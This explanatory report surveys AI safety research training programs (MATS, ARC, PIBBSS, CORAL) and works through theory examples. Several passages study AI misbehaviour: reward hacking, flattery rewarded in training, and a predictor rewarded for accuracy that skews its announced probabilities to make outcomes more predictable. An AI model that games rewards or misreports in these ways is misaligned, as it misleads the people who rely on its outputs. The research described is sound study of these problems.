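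A stream on deep learning theory also begins with trained systems, but it replaces them with models simple enough to solve. One is the RL perceptron, a single-layer network that makes a series of decisions and gets a reward only when enough of them are right. If the network is very large, researchers can describe its progress with a few averages, such as how closely its weights match those of an ideal network, and study the equations these averages follow. Fellows extend the model to failures seen in modern training, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. It is hard to know which features of the simple model apply to real systems.

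The stream on proofs approaches trust differently. Its mentors study when an AI system can prove to someone with much less computing power that an answer is correct. A classic example is multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B. If a system claims that the product is C, a checker can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million. The checker doesn't have to judge the system's honesty or know its past answers. Most questions people want to ask an AI don't have such a convenient structure, and much of the research is about how widely the method can be applied. The mentors often pair a theorem with an experiment on a frontier model or on a tiny "fruit-fly" model.

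The last two streams are closer to philosophy. One aims to make AI better at "conceptual" tasks, which have no clear answer to check against but where people can still make progress by argument. Its mentors expect AI to soon do most important work, including alignment research. They doubt that ordinary commercial training will improve conceptual reasoning, and fear it may even get worse if training rewards flattery. They are also interested in acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about what the other would do. The other stream studies what makes something a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and how anyone could tell whether an AI system qualifies.

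These six share an interest in general principles, but a fellow could finish most of them without learning any agent foundations. The list also changes between cohorts. An earlier version of the track at MATS included provable defenses for AI systems and ways to improve human institutions, but only Demski's stream was clearly agent foundations. It also had a stream on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible solutions affects what it learns. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, most projects in that stream combine theory and experiment, and a fellow might prove that a sampling method converges or use such methods to investigate why a model becomes misaligned. Someone who wants to train in agent foundations may therefore have few mentors to choose from in a given cohort.

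### Ten weeks with Abram Demski

Fellows in Demski's stream must be able to read and write proofs and must know some probability and expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The MATS page *Abram Demski* lists two other subjects as helpful. The more important is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before receiving its evidence. The other is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

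Demski wants fellows with both philosophical and mathematical skill. A fellow with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or judge proofs, while a mathematician without philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. The second weakness is probably harder to notice, because a correct proof looks like progress even if nobody needed the theorem.

Participants spend the first two weeks choosing a topic within Demski's research. He starts from the view that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Any such argument needs assumptions, so researchers have to state them and connect them rigorously to the conclusion. He thinks nobody yet knows how to do this when one agent must trust another. Past observations are a weak guide to what an intelligent agent will do, because it may deliberately break a reliable pattern.

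He begins with an agent that must decide whether to trust itself, which he considers simpler but already difficult. A suitable exercise for a new fellow would be to take the definition of full trust and make the trusted party the agent's own later self:

P_today(X | P_tomorrow(X) = p) = p.

If I learn that tomorrow I will think X has probability p, self-trust means thinking so today. This is sensible when tomorrow's self has more evidence or has spent more time calculating, but absurd if I know that tonight I will take a drug that makes people certain they can fly. A good definition of self-trust must cover the first case and exclude the second. It can't simply require tomorrow's beliefs to be correct, because then the agent would have to know the answer already. "Logical Induction" proves that its method comes to trust its own future probabilities in a certain sense, but it does not settle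 what happens when the later self has different goals or when the other party is a separate agent.

Over ten weeks, each fellow has about 30 hours of scheduled meetings with Demski, 10 of them one-to-one. MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week, so they spend more than nine tenths of their working time outside these meetings. MATS says that fellows work mainly with Demski, though two fellows may collaborate if their topics overlap. Demski, now a research scientist at AFFINE, is based in Grand Rapids, Michigan, while most MATS fellows are in Berkeley, so many of the meetings presumably take place by video.

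Settling the topic in week 2 leaves eight weeks for the research. According to MATS, fellows traditionally present their work at a symposium at the end. By then, MATS expects every Theory fellow to have produced a paper, technical report, formal result or conceptual write-up. The option of a conceptual write-up matters in a stream like Demski's, where a fellow may spend the whole program discovering that a promising definition doesn't work.

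Besides the extension, MATS (2026) announced a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, arguing that foundational problems often need years of sustained work. The Residency isn't only for theorists, but its length suits them better than the main program's.

### Working in ARC's office

ARC's fellows work in its Berkeley office. Each has an official mentor, whom they meet for at least an hour a week and often for two or three. ARC expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their research. In a 40-hour week, that is about ten hours with more than one researcher, over three times the scheduled contact in Demski's stream.

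Fellows at ARC can also change direction more easily than Demski's. Most work on several projects during their stay, and some have several mentors. This is valuable in mathematics, where people often can't tell whether a problem is tractable until they have spent some weeks on it. If a problem turns out to be hopeless, an ARC fellow can join another project in the same office, while a fellow of Demski's can also change topic but has to find the new one with the same mentor and in fewer meetings.

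The drawback is that ARC's fellows work on ARC's agenda and, surrounded by its researchers, will probably come to see alignment as they do. Under Demski's arrangement, people work alone on a hard question for most of the week, which suits those who are already independent but may be miserable for others.

Ngo combines some features of both. In autumn 2026 he planned to be available to fellows in person for discussion about two days a week, and to let them choose their subject. Few mentors can give that much time, and the mentor has to live near the fellows. The AI welfare mentor offers an hour a week online and answers questions by message in between.

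### One finished result: predictions that change the outcome

In summer 2022, Johannes Treutlein was one of Hubinger's fellows and Rubi Hudson was a fellow of Leo Gao's. Some researchers hoped at the time that an AI system that only made predictions would be safer than one that pursued goals. But such a system can still affect the world, because people act on its predictions. If a trusted system announces that a bank is likely to fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. Treutlein and Hudson, working with Caspar Oesterheld, asked whether rewarding such a system for accuracy would at least make it honest.

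Let p be the system's announced probability that the bank will fail, and let f(p) be the actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The system is honest if p = f(p), meaning p is a fixed point of f. Suppose the system is penalized (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. This is a standard "proper" scoring rule, which means that when announcements have no influence, the system minimizes its expected penalty by announcing exactly what it believes.

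With influence, the expected penalty becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part measures how wrong the announcement is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when failure and survival are equally likely. The system can therefore gain by being somewhat wrong if this makes the outcome more certain.

If, for example, f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, the only honest announcement is 60%, because 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected penalty is 0.24. If the system announces 80% instead, the actual probability rises to 68%. The announcement is then wrong by 12 percentage points, but the expected penalty falls to 0.232, the lowest possible. A system trained only to be accurate would therefore exaggerate the danger and make the bank more likely to fail, even if that isn't its goal.

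The problem isn't special to this penalty. Any smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question corresponds to a convex function G, and the expected score, which the system now tries to maximize, is

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

The slope of this expression is G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p). At an honest announcement the first term is zero, which leaves G′(p)f′(p). The system can improve its score by moving its announcement slightly away from the honest one, unless a small change in the announcement has no effect on the outcome or G is flat at that point. Announcements of exactly 0 or 100% need separate treatment. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld published the result in December 2022 as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*.

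*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a 2023 conference paper that added Emery Cooper as an author, offers a partial remedy. For yes-or-no questions, if announcements have only limited influence, a suitable scoring rule brings the best announcement as close to honesty as desired. By the slope formula, the slope is zero at the best announcement, so the error p − f(p) equals f′(p) multiplied by G′(p)/G″(p). With G(p) = e^(kp), that ratio is 1/k, so a large k makes the error small. In the bank example, k = 20 reduces the error from 12 percentage points to 2.

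The four researchers also proved that no scoring rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two possible answers, which rules out a simple fix for most real uses. They found that a predictor would report a fixed point if it treated the outcome's probability as given and ignored its own influence. It remained unclear how to train a large network to reason this way and how to confirm that it does. Honesty can also leave the system a choice between outcomes, since both "5%" and "90%" may be accurate once announced if panic is strong enough.

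The work suited a short program because the question was narrow, a counterexample takes a few lines of algebra, and the first result was worth publishing before the rest existed. That result still didn't appear until December, and the conference paper came out the following year. Treutlein had also published with Oesterheld before joining the program, so a fellow new to research would probably move more slowly.

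## The PIBBSS fellowship for scientists from other fields

Like Treutlein, most PIBBSS fellows have research experience before they start, but usually in fields that have little to do with AI. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann, whose background is in political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science, founded the organization in 2021 with a colleague known as TJ. When the organization changed its name to PrincInt, the fellowship kept the name PIBBSS.

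### What ants and brains might teach about AI

Army ants hunt in large raids that no single ant directs, and a market can reach a price that reflects information no single trader has. PIBBSS bets that the principles behind such behavior don't depend entirely on what a system is made of. If so, some of them should also hold for AI, and people who study organisms, brains, markets or societies can contribute to alignment. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow who had studied army ants, ran experiments at PIBBSS to test whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

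Nobody can experiment on future AI systems, so examples of intelligence in nature are useful extra evidence. When unrelated systems arrive at the same solution, it is often because they face the same problem. Octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because both had to form images from light. If cells, animals and companies all pursue goals in a similar way, AI systems might too.

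Alignment research has already drawn on biology. "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, used evolution to illustrate how training could go wrong. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training that rewards a network for one thing may similarly produce a system that pursues another. An evolutionary biologist could ask under what conditions selection produces animals whose behavior closely tracks reproduction. Few alignment researchers know enough biology to answer that, and few biologists have studied alignment, so pairing them on a project is much quicker than retraining either.

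The main doubt is whether such analogies transfer. A result about one system applies to another only if the conditions that make it true hold in both. Natural selection works on random variation and keeps the organisms that leave more offspring. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error and then adjusts them all. A biologist's explanation of why populations become robust to random mutation may have no counterpart in a trained network if it depends on the mutations being random. A mistaken analogy would also be easy to miss, because the mentor is an expert on AI and the fellow on biology, but neither is an expert on the connection between them.

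One project that the organizers offered before the first fellowship could fail at several steps. Rainforests have plenty of energy and many species, many of which feed in simple, specialized ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them rely on more general intelligence to find food. Perhaps abundant computing power would similarly favor many specialized AI services over a few general agents. The fellow would first have to find out whether the pattern holds in deserts and mountains, then whether ecologists' models of energy flow explain it, and finally whether anything in those models corresponds to computing power or economic incentives.

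In its retrospective on the 2022 cohort, PIBBSS says it is skeptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake and wants a specific reason to expect that a field will help. The fellowship also doesn't depend wholly on analogies. A good neuroscientist knows how to design experiments and analyze messy data, and those skills may be useful in AI safety even if nothing about the brain applies.

### From the written application to the symposium

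The call for the Cape Town cohort lists mathematics, physics, neuroscience, philosophy, ecology, linguistics and political and economic theory among the relevant fields. People without a doctorate could also apply if they had comparable research experience. Applicants did not need a project in mind. They first submitted a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional samples of work. In three interview stages, they then discussed their interests, developed a project proposal and found a mentor. A PIBBSS fellow therefore arrives with at least the outline of a project, whereas Demski's fellows at MATS choose a topic after they start. Applications closed on 20 July 2026, and PIBBSS promised decisions by mid-September for a November start.

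According to Ogar (2026), in *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)*, fellows join a remote reading group on the risks of AI before the program starts. They then meet for an opening retreat of several days. The 2022 retreat was near Oxford and included sessions on how advanced AI could go wrong, how alignment researchers argue about systems nobody has built, and the mathematics of information and reinforcement learning. Fellows then do three months of full-time research, with regular talks by outside speakers. The program ends with a closing retreat and a public symposium.

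In 2022 fellows could work from anywhere, with an optional office in Prague. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić write in *Retrospective* that for 2023 they brought everyone to Prague for the second half and asked each fellow for a report at the start, middle and end. The reports set out the goal, the plan, how the research would reduce risk and how it might fail. Ammann and Nešić credit the reports with improving the amount and quality of what fellows wrote. They also added the symposium, which about 170 people attended. The 2024 fellowship took place entirely in London, and the budget no longer covered a closing retreat. PIBBSS later said that it had underestimated the value of a clear ending.

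Two cohorts started in 2026, each with about 20 places. The summer fellowship in London ran from June to September, and PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus housing support. The Cape Town fellowship, the first in the southern hemisphere, runs from November 2026 to February 2027. Its stipend is $3,000, but fellows also get accommodation, lunch and dinner on working days, and a return flight.

Stipends are only part of the cost. In early 2025 PIBBSS estimated that each additional fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. In *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Good Ventures reports three grants totaling $1,686,290 for that year's fellowship, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

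### Who teaches whom

A PIBBSS fellow is the expert on the half of the project that draws on their own field, whereas in an apprenticeship the mentor usually knows more about every part. The PIBBSS mentor knows which questions matter for alignment, what others have already tried and which assumptions about AI are unrealistic. Past mentors include Demski, John Wentworth and Jan Kulveit, according to PIBBSS, and Vanessa Kosoy mentored in the summer of 2026.

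When the match is good, mentoring can take little time and teach the mentor something. One mentor in 2023 reported receiving pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another learned a theorem that a fellow had proved about when an agent would choose to keep its current way of making decisions. Of the ten mentors who answered PIBBSS's 2022 survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of these thought it was better. In 2024, eight of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again. These are good results, though disappointed mentors may have been less likely to answer.

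The arrangement also lets some people work without a mentor. PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows in 2023, and a handful of the fellows pursued their own research. The organizers allowed this only if they were excited about the idea and had evidence that the person could work independently. They thought it had gone well and could partly relieve the field's shortage of mentors. It would be much harder with people straight out of university.

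Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 of grant money partly because of how it differs from MATS. *Why I funded PIBBSS* describes "Connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Kidd thinks they are rare and take years to develop, and that MATS is far from ideal for them because it is too short, selects fellows to suit established mentors, and mostly teaches scientific and engineering skills. PIBBSS takes bigger risks on original ideas. But its fellowship is also short, at three months, and Kidd estimates that a Connector needs 12 to 24 months of training.

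Kidd was less sure about how PIBBSS chooses its fellows. MATS had found selection very difficult even with established mentors judging applicants, and choosing among speculative ideas from a dozen disciplines seems harder. Kidd urged PIBBSS to publish its selection process and invite criticism.

### Where the matching breaks down

In their account of the first cohort, PIBBSS's organizers are unusually frank about what went wrong. They compared how projects in different subjects had gone. Eleven of the 20 fellows worked on agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, including digital ones. Roughly half of these projects gained what the organizers called research momentum. About five fellows worked on the foundations of present-day machine learning, where results varied more and mentors were less enthusiastic afterwards.

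The organizers' explanation is that theorists of agency already ask questions much like those of decision theorists, cognitive scientists and people who study complex systems. A newcomer from one of these fields can join the discussion with familiar concepts and needs only some guidance towards the questions that matter for AI. Deep learning has no such shared vocabulary, so anyone applying evolutionary theory to a trained network must first work out what corresponds to a gene, a generation or an environment, and there may be no good answer. Most of the machine-learning projects that succeeded had fellows who already knew the subject.

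This is consistent with the doubt about analogies, but it may also make the theoretical projects look better than they were. Someone who compares networks with evolving populations can run an experiment and find that the comparison fails. A project that clarifies the concept of a goal is much less likely to fail this visibly, so it can keep its momentum longer whether or not it is right. The organizers and mentors who judged the progress had also chosen the projects.

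The difficulty continued in later years. A 2023 fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability and that some might not translate into anything useful. By then, PIBBSS had planned to teach more machine learning and to give more weight to previous experience with it. After the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS still listed technical support for experiments among the things to improve.

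In 2022 the organizers judged that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it was in a form others could read by the end of the summer. They suspected that fellows were aiming for journal papers, which count for more in an academic career than forum posts but take far longer. When a reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the research, the organizers replied that much of it was unpublished. Some fellows were still working on their projects, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. Other professional duties may also have reduced the time fellows gave to the program.

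PIBBSS had particular trouble recruiting from the theoretical social sciences. Its first call for applications attracted strong candidates from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and did reasonably well in biology and computational social science, but drew few good applications from legal and political theory, institutional economics or sociology. A year later, most fellows still studied natural systems. Ammann and Nešić continued to believe that there were valuable lessons to learn from social systems, but they had made more progress with neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who study dynamical systems.

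Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, produced the best-known project from the social sciences, a proposal to change liability law for AI companies. Developers would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent, and courts could add punitive damages to cover risks too large for anyone to insure. Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or kill its victims' heirs, because it couldn't compensate anyone afterward. Vox covered the paper, and AI safety researchers received it well. But the paper treats law as a way to control companies and doesn't depend on any similarity between societies and AI, so its success supports recruiting lawyers more than it supports PIBBSS's premise.

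### Reputation and cultural evolution among language models

Aron Vallinder's 2024 project used two ideas from the study of evolution. The first, indirect reciprocity, is an explanation of why people help strangers who will never repay them. People who help gain a good reputation, and others then help them.

Suppose that helping someone costs c and gives the other person a benefit b, and that people know a stranger's record with probability q. Suppose also that everyone helps unless they know that the other person refuses to help. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, someone who helps gains b − c. Someone who never helps pays nothing, but receives help only from people who don't know this, and so gains b(1 − q) on average. Helping is the better policy if

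b − c > b(1 − q), or equivalently q > c/b.

If help benefits the recipient twice as much as it burdens the helper, people must know a stranger's record more than half the time. Otherwise selfish people do better than those who help, and cooperation tends to collapse.

The other idea is cultural evolution, in which behavior spreads because people copy those who do well. It requires variation in behavior, a way for successful behavior to survive, and a way to pass it on. Vallinder and a mentor, Edward Hughes, studied when stable norms of cooperation would evolve this way among agents that run on language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the project and describes it in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

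In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, each agent wrote a strategy in words and then played a game in which it could give up some of its resources so that another agent would gain more than it gave up. Agents had some information about how others had behaved. Those that ended with the most resources survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups benefited when agents could also give up resources to punish others.

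PIBBSS concluded that researchers can usefully apply concepts from cultural evolution to AI systems, and a conference on multi-agent systems accepted the work as an extended abstract. The framework did transfer, since it led to an experiment that found a difference between models that tests of single agents would probably have missed. But the inequality doesn't predict which model will cooperate, and Vallinder and Hughes built the copying into the experiment. How far the results apply to AI agents in ordinary use depends on whether those agents see each other's records and copy successful strategies, which has to be checked separately. The three models are about two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

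### Free energy and training that gets stuck

Guillaume Corlouer, a fellow in 2023, tested a theory that shares one of its central tools with physics. Physicists use free energy to work out which state a system with many parts will probably be in. A state can be likely because its energy is low, or because there are very many ways of being in it. Singular learning theory applies similar reasoning to the possible settings of a model's parameters. After n data points, the free energy of a group of neighboring settings is approximately

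F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the error of the best setting in the group. The number λ is smaller if the error stays low over a wider area. A Bayesian learner, which considers every setting and weights each by how well it fits the data, gives the group a weight of about e^(−F). It therefore prefers accurate solutions and, among equally accurate ones, those with a small λ.

A model with one parameter w is enough to show this. Let it predict y from x by the formula

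y = w²(w − 1)x,

and suppose that y is really just noise, so the best prediction is always zero. Both w = 0 and w = 1 give that prediction. Near w = 1 the extra error grows like (w − 1)², which makes λ equal to 1/2. Near w = 0 it grows like w⁴, which is much flatter, and λ is 1/4. After 10,000 data points, the learner gives the flat solution about ten times as much weight as the other, if constant factors are ignored. In the theory's terms w = 0 is singular and w = 1 is regular.

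Engineers instead train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps a single setting and adjusts it after each small batch of data. Corlouer wanted to know whether SGD ends up where the theory suggests. The project simulated many runs of SGD on models with one or two parameters, using formulas of the same general type as the one above.

The theory and the simulations agreed when SGD moved from a regular region to a singular one, but they seemed to conflict when SGD got stuck in a singular region. The one-parameter model may explain why. Each adjustment is proportional to the slope of w²(w − 1). At w = 1 the slope is 1, so noisy data keep moving the parameter, and a large enough step can carry it into the flat region. At w = 0 the slope is zero, so no data point moves it. This isn't a problem if w = 0 is also the solution the theory predicts. But if a model has two flat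 solutions, one flatter than the other, SGD may stay at the less flat one indefinitely. Corlouer found that singular regions slowed training and seemed to make SGD much less likely to escape to another region.

The result matters because some researchers hope to use singular learning theory to explain what happens inside trained networks. If SGD gets stuck, the solution it reaches depends partly on where it started and the path it took, and the formula for F includes neither. But a network with billions of parameters gives SGD many more directions in which to escape, so the problem may be less serious in practice. The project tested the theory in a case small enough to understand completely, which is work well suited to a short fellowship. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto and a fellow in 2024, later worked on the smaller terms that the approximation for F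 omits, including the constant factors.

### Affiliates, cooperative AI and the Fields Institute

The three-month fellowship is long enough for a first result but seldom for a research agenda. In late 2023 PIBBSS began hiring affiliates, researchers who work on their own agendas with its support. It expected to hire two to six people at first, and looked for scholarly ability, good judgment about research and a strong understanding of AI risk. It offered them $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to 12 or more. The stipend later rose to between $6,000 and $10,000 a month, according to PrincInt's *Connecting scientists*. Affiliates write a quarterly report, attend retreats and typically speak to a staff member every two weeks. They have no assigned mentor, so the program suits people who already know what they want to work on.

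Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, was one of the first affiliates. PIBBSS counts as one of its outputs the work he did with colleagues on the patterns of belief inside trained networks, the discovery behind one of the theory streams at MATS. PIBBSS staff helped with the experiments, and the program tries to pair theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers so that the theorists don't have to learn everything themselves. Shai later founded a research organization, Simplex. Another affiliate, Fernando Rosas, was so senior that most programs for beginners would have had little to offer him. He had published more than 125 papers, many of them on complex systems, but didn't know how to start working on AI safety until a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024.

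The Cooperative AI track is part of the regular fellowship. For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for up to six fellows to study how AI systems cooperate, what they reveal to each other and how groups of them behave. PIBBSS sought game theorists and biologists. It also sought people from behavioral economics, political science, organizational psychology and anthropology, which are close to the fields it had struggled to reach in 2022. It offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. A narrower subject may help with recruitment, because a political scientist who studies coalitions can easily see how that work applies to groups of AI agents. The foundation counts Vallinder among the track's fellows, although his project began before PIBBSS announced the track.

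The longest posts last two years and are at the Fields Institute, a mathematical research center. They pay between 70,000 and 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. According to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*, the posts depend on funding and are open to people with doctorates in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. The research concerns the mathematics of interpretability. One suggested approach is renormalization, a method physicists use to describe a system at larger and larger scales by averaging out small details. Applied to a neural network, it might show which details of its billions of parameters affect its behavior.

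### From agency toward interpretability

PIBBSS's retrospectives show that the fellowship moved away from studying agency between 2022 and 2024. The table gives the organizers' figures for 2022 and a rough count from the project lists for 2023 and 2024. Several projects could fit more than one column or none.

| Cohort | Fellows | Agency and decision theory | Interpretability and the theory of deep learning |
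|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | About 5 | At most about 7 |
| 2023 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 12 | 2 | 5 |

In 2023 Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would extend updateless decision theory to uncertainty about mathematical facts. Soto found one with many of the desired properties but without some important ones, and also identified properties that conflict with each other. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals, and asked whether an agent designed to pursue its goals less aggressively would choose to stay that way.

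By 2024 projects like these were rarer. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. Clarke found that the features don't occur independently. A few combinations appear very often and most hardly ever do, so interpreting each feature alone may be misleading. PIBBSS noted that the 2024 projects dealt more with present-day systems than those of the year before, and it planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for 2025.

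Kidd had noticed the same trend and thought it would be a mistake to go further. Interpretability may be easier to fund, but other institutions already support it, and Kidd wanted PIBBSS to remain a home for "weird ideas". In its appeal for funds, PIBBSS agrees with pure theorists, among whom it names MIRI and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, that safety will need new concepts. But it values experiments more as a way to find them, and believes that careful work on current models can lead to results that apply more widely. It also criticizes mainstream interpretability for making too little effort to rule out coincidence and for relying on the labels that researchers attach to features.

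This defense is reasonable, because theorists who never test their ideas can spend years on the wrong ones, but it doesn't fully answer Kidd. Researchers can get evidence from current models about how networks represent the world, but much less about whether a system that rewrites itself would keep its goals. A program that favors questions with quick experimental tests will tend to drop questions like the second, even if nobody decides to.

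PrincInt has since focused more on interpretability. Its *Introducing PIRAMID* announces an internal research division that uses statistical physics to understand what happens inside neural networks, and the Fields posts have the same focus. Liokumovich's graduate course at Fields this autumn is broader, with sessions on game theory, oversight and formal guarantees. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* spends one of its ten teaching weeks on agency and decision theory and two on the structure and uses of neural activity.

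The fellowship remains open to a wider range of research than the research division. Kosoy was a mentor in 2026, so a mathematician could still apply to work on agent foundations there. PrincInt also helped develop a residency with Iliad for applied mathematicians. However, PrincInt's newest long-term posts are mostly for work on neural networks, so few of them would suit someone who wants to continue with agent foundations after the three-month fellowship.

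## ALTER, CORAL and training in one research agenda

CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's research group, is one of the few places where a PIBBSS fellow might continue with agent foundations. When Kosoy invited people to work with her at PIBBSS in the summer of 2026, she said that exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if it had the money. By then she had spent almost four years trying to find and train people for her learning-theoretic agenda (LTA). It aims for a mathematical theory of learning agents that would let researchers prove, under stated assumptions, that an AI design is safe. The agenda has plenty of problems for newcomers, but it takes a long time to learn and very few people can teach it.

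### Regret and irreversible mistakes

Much of the agenda concerns regret, which measures how much an agent loses because it has to learn. Suppose an agent acts for T rounds in an environment it doesn't know. Its regret is

R(T) = (expected total reward of the best strategy for that environment) − (expected total reward of the agent).

A regret bound is a proven limit on R(T) that holds in every environment of a given class. If the limit is √T, the agent loses at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds and at most 1,000 over a million. The limit on its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps shrinking, so in the long run the agent does about as well per round as if it had known the environment from the start.

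Kosoy wants such bounds because they show what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives the example of an AI system whose designers need to know whether it will receive enough information to learn human values in a practical amount of time. She compares the results she hopes for with proofs in cryptography. A proof replaces a series of doubtful steps with assumptions people can check. It can't make a system completely safe, just as a secure protocol can't stop someone from using their birthday as a password.

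Regret bounds usually require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that an agent must choose between doors A and B without knowing which is the good one. The good door leads to a room that gives a point every round, the other leads to a room that gives nothing, and the agent can never leave the room it enters. If it chooses A with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T when A is the good door and qT when B is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so every strategy loses an average of at least half a point per round in one of the two cases.

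Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps, and considers it an open problem what guarantee should replace the usual one. One of her suggestions is that the agent start with actions already known to be safe and use them to discover others. Theorists would then compare the agent only with strategies it could have discovered this way. Newcomers must therefore learn where the standard theory stops working, as well as the theory itself.

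### Planning with sets of probabilities

The standard theory also has the grain of truth problem, in which the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses, especially when it contains other agents of similar ability. For example, if Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation ever ends.

Kosoy and Alex Appel, a longtime collaborator, developed infra-Bayesianism for such cases. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, adds a further purpose, which is to handle environments that can predict what the agent will do and reward or punish it in advance. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over what may happen. An infra-Bayesian one gives a set H of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the strategy π that has the best worst case:

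max over π of [ min over μ in H of E_μ(reward of π) ].

Suppose a courier can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge takes 20 minutes, or 60 on the 10% of days with roadworks, so it averages 24. The tunnel takes 10 minutes, or 90 if a rival blocks it. The courier has no idea how often the rival will block it, so H contains every probability from 0 to 1. The tunnel's worst average is 90 minutes, so the courier takes the bridge, which averages 24 minutes whatever the rival does.

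This may be too cautious if the rival hardly ever interferes, so the courier can also consider a narrower hypothesis, such as that the rival blocks the tunnel on at most 5% of days. If that is true, the tunnel takes at most 14 minutes on average. The courier can try the tunnel and go back to the bridge if blockages are too common. Under an infra-Bayesian regret bound, a learner eventually does about as well as any of its true hypotheses guarantees, even if none of them describes the rival completely.

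### Fifteen textbooks before the agenda itself

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* begins with about 15 textbooks, though she recommends only certain chapters of most of them. The books cover computational complexity, lambda calculus, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory, category theory and several branches of machine-learning theory. The list then gives half a dozen research papers on reinforcement learning, two longer works on agent foundations, and finally the agenda's own results. Kosoy admits she hasn't read all of the material cover to cover.

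Few degrees cover all of this. A mathematician who specializes in analysis may never have studied computational complexity, and a computer scientist may know no functional analysis. Even someone with a doctorate in a relevant field will probably have months of reading to do, which is a serious problem when a fellowship lasts only ten or twelve weeks.

Kosoy has tried to make the preparation less dependent on her own time. She published recordings of the talks she gave to her MATS fellows in early 2024, though they leave out two important topics, according to *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*. She later posted recordings of an online course in statistical learning theory for people who wanted to work on the agenda.

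### The first hire and the ALTER fellowship

Kosoy first tried to expand the research through ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that David Manheim directs and on whose board she sits. In 2022 ALTER advertised a post with a salary of $60,000 to $180,000, depending on the candidate's record. A grant from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the post. Kosoy let candidates propose their own problems or choose from a list of open ones, which included developing a theory of learning in environments with traps and finding a way to prevent an AI system from learning about one subject while it learns about others.

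The person they hired was expected to need little or no guidance, but ALTER (2023) called the hire "not as successful as hoped". As a result, Kosoy would in future give more guidance and hire people only once she understood what they planned to do. ALTER also wanted a research manager but had no money for one. It gave no details of what had gone wrong, so the case is weak evidence about anything except the need for supervision.

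FTX collapsed in the meantime. ALTER reported in December 2023 that it had returned the unspent part of its grant, about two thirds. Money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and the winner decides where they go, replaced the grant. A separate American project took over this funding and hired the mathematician Gergely Szucs, then Appel the following year. According to ALTER, Szucs left in 2025 for interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment.

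ALTER's own fellowship had little to do with Kosoy's agenda. Its first AI safety fellow, Ram Rachum, studied cooperation and deception among machine-learning agents, working with academics and DeepMind researchers. ALTER had met him through a conference it organized in Israel in 2022. Rachum also helped organize a London conference on disobedience in AI, and a leading conference on multi-agent systems accepted one of his papers. By the time the fellowship ended in late 2023, he was looking for money to continue.

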